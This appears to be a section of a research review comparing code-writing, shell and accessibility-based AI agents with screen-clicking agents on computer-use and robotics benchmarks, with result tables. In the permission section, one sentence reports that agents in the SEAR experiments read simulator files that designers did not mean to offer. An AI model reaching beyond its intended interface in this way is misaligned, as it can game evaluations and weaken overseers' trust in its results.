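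The same agent passed every task in Godot, a program for making games, but only 9.8 percent in RenderDoc, which developers use to debug graphics. Results varied less for agents that click. An application's developers have to provide buttons for its main functions, but they may never write commands for those functions.

An agent that can write its own programs might fill some of these gaps. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested such agents on only the 343 tasks that seemed possible from a terminal, but agents that clicked still passed more of them. The command-line agent was much faster, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with commands and code and 622 seconds when it clicked.

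The choice of tasks can also favour commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen because they suit commands, such as filtering items by several conditions. Every agent limited to bash beat every agent that used the screen, but the best bash agent passed only 68.9 percent of the tasks.

### Mixing code and clicking in 2026

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). A screenshot may not show whether an agent has completed and saved such work correctly. The agent in *StateAct* (2026) therefore works first with files, application data and the structure of web pages, and leaves clicking to a specialist.

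*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only a shell. With shell commands, the model can edit files, control a browser through its debugging interface, or move the mouse. It takes a screenshot only when it needs one.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds accessibility data, which applications supply for screen readers and other assistive technology. These data list buttons and fields by name and what each can do, so an agent can press a button without finding it in an image. The table compares both systems with the same models' official results, which mostly come from agents that control the screen.

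| Model | System | Average score (%) | Fully completed (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Official | 47.5 | 13.9 | $16.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | CUAWright | 63.2 | 25.7 | $10.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 62.7 | 27.3 | $13.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CUAWright | 67.9 | 27.6 | $4.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 68.3 | 31.4 | $28.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hybrid Computer Use | 72.1 | 35.2 | $22.70 |

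The gain in average score shrinks from 15.7 points for GPT-5.5 to 5.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.8 for Claude Opus 5. This may be because stronger models are better at using the screen, although the last comparison involves a different system. Lu and colleagues also left out three tasks, and a price cut accounts for a little of the saving with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these interfaces is universal in practice yet, since even the best result in the table leaves almost two thirds of the tasks incomplete.

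In an ablation on the original OSWorld, Wang and colleagues removed the tools for screenshots and clicking. GPT-5.4's score barely changed, going from 65.6 to 66.1 percent. Removing the accessibility tools lowered it to 62.8 percent. The model could do without its screen tools largely because developers had already described their applications' controls for people with disabilities. These descriptions have gaps, though, and may leave out custom-drawn elements.

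Models also use the same connections differently. GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tools for 80 percent of its accessibility and screen calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen tools for 94 percent.

For a test on Macs, the researchers had to select 28 tasks that required the graphical interface. An agent with a shell could do many of the other tasks without it, because the applications already came with scripting commands or command-line tools.

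### Sight

A text-only model can work with images by writing code that calls software to turn them into numbers or words. In the SEAR robot study, the text-only model DeepSeek V4 Flash used one tool to outline a named object in a camera image, then calculated the object's position from a depth image. On RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks, it succeeded 23.1 percent of the time without a skill library, compared with 18.3 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which can read images. It did worse than Gemini on two easier sets, and it had no fallback when the outlining tool missed an object.

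*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control simulated robots by writing Python. The models succeeded less often when they were shown camera images between programs than when they were given only the programs' text output. Success rose when a separate vision model described the scene and any changes in words. The researchers suspect that models have had little training in reading images of physical work while writing code.

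Code can also help a model that can already process images. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 had to write a program that reproduced a solid object from four views. Its shapes overlapped the correct ones by 43.8 percent when it answered in one turn. The overlap rose to 79.0 percent with CUAWright, which let it draw, measure and revise its attempts.

A program that uses vision also depends on its author's assumptions. When Wang and colleagues moved the camera in SEAR, the success rate of finished programs fell to 9 percent because they still calculated positions from the old camera angle. A neural network trained to turn images and instructions directly into movements still succeeded 69 percent of the time.

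### Quick reactions

A program can react faster than the model that wrote it. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, used the SEAR software to teach a robot hand to type on a number pad. After two and a half hours of practice, the hand typed the first 100 digits of π three times, at 5.1 keys per second and with one mistake in total.

A model that chose each keystroke separately would struggle to keep up. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) trained a fairly small model to control two simulated robot arms. It took about 400 milliseconds to produce each action, so it could make at most 2.5 decisions per second. Making each action cover a longer movement helps when the movement is predictable. If something unexpected happens partway through, either a program must already contain the right response or the model must be fast enough to supply it.

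### Permission

Code can't complete a task that depends on an account or server the agent can't access. Eight of OSWorld's original 369 tasks involve Google Drive, and Epoch AI reports that most evaluations leave them out because of technical problems with Google accounts. Lu and colleagues dropped two tasks from OSWorld 2.0 because the required GitLab server was unavailable. An agent using a graphical interface would need the same account or server, so this limit isn't specific to code.

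The model's provider can also block a task. In one comparison in *Hybrid Computer Use*, the provider's cybersecurity safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from attempting one. But code can also reach things that designers didn't mean to offer, such as the simulator files that SEAR's agents read.

### Robots with simpler functions

Code can control robots because engineers have connected their motors and sensors to computers. Designers often add high-level functions, like those that let Voyager hunt or smelt with a single call. Fu and colleagues tested how much 12 models depend on such functions in seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube or passing an object between two arms. Each model had one attempt per trial to write a program.

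| Setting | Object positions | Functions | Examples of their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact, from the simulator | High-level | No |
| S2 | Estimated from cameras | High-level | No |
| S3 | Estimated from cameras | Low-level | Yes |
| S4 | Estimated from cameras | Low-level | No |

The low-level functions include one that outlines a named object in an image and one that calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper in a given position. The model has to write the steps in between.

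Average success fell from each setting to the next. Only the step from S2 to S3 replaced high-level functions with low-level ones; the others made the robot's information less exact or removed examples. But the models received examples in S3 that they lacked in S2, which should have helped them, so losing the high-level functions may have lowered success by more than the measured drop.

Seven of the researchers also wrote programs with the same functions, and these succeeded 88.5 percent of the time on average. No model matched this in S4, but the researchers could test and correct their programs first. When Gemini 3 Pro could work in several turns and was given descriptions of what had changed, it did better with low-level functions than it had with high-level ones in a single turn. A system that also had a skill library and combined several candidate programs matched or beat the researchers'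 programs on four of the seven tasks.

Reinforcement learning also raised a small Qwen model's success rate at lifting a cube with a real robot arm from 24 to 84 percent. The model had the same functions before and after training, so it had learned to write better programs with them. Even the fuller system averaged only 12 to 26 percent success on household tasks with rearranged objects or changed instructions.

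### Leaving a program or staying in control

In the SEAR experiments with a real two-armed robot, models practised a task and then left a finished program to perform it. Wang and colleagues also had two of the models control the robot live, and these could look at the scene before each command. The scores in the table include partial credit for incomplete work. For block stacking, the score is the tower's average height as a percentage of ten blocks.

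| Task | GPT-6 Astra, program | GPT-6 Astra, live | Fable 5.1, program | Fable 5.1, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a bowl | 50 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Turn a cup upright | 50 | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Stack blocks | 17 | 60 | 71 | 52 |
| Spell "SEAR" with letters | 30 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 41.4 | 88.0 | 70.2 | 66.4 |

GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its score when it controlled the robot live, sending one command at a time and looking at about one image per arm movement. In at least 9 of its 25 live attempts, it used a new image to find and correct a mistake.

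Fable 5.1 could have worked the same way but wrote scripts instead. The scripts grew from 202 to 3,576 lines over the five tasks and issued 99 percent of its commands. It looked at only one image for every seven movements. Its average score hardly changed, and on the four tasks other than stacking it scored 70 percent either way.

GPT-6 Astra's finished programs had to work without the model, whereas live control let the model respond to what happened as well as issue single commands. Its gain under live control therefore doesn't show that single commands are better than code in general. Many finished programs also failed because of rules the models had set themselves. Fable's programs, for example, limited the gripper's reach to 0.49 metres. A model in live control could have tried tilting the gripper, which would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres.

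The evidence is thin because each model had one practice run, and each task had ten test scenes for programs and five for live control. The live stacking runs also followed a different stopping rule. The median attempt took 12.8 minutes with live control and 3.8 minutes with a program.

### Who builds the next connection

Aggarwal and Welleck instead propose a screen, mouse and keyboard as a universal interface. They used one agent in four competitions on navigation and on finding objects in videos and 3D scans, changing only the software it operated. It came first, second, third and sixth. When they replaced the screen controls with text commands for the same software, scores changed by no more than four points, and each interface did better in two competitions.

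The agent stayed the same across competitions, but people had to write new software for each one, and that software did some of the hardest work. In the competition on 3D scans, the agent clicked on a part, such as a drawer handle, and other models in the software worked out its exact outline. As with code, the agent could use the screen for a new task only after someone had built a connection between the screen and the task.

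Agents can now build some of these connections themselves. In CaP-X, Gemini 3 Pro picked out common steps from successful programs, and these became a library of nine reusable functions. The functions replaced some of what people had written by hand, but they still relied on the robot's cameras and motors and on low-level functions that engineers had supplied.
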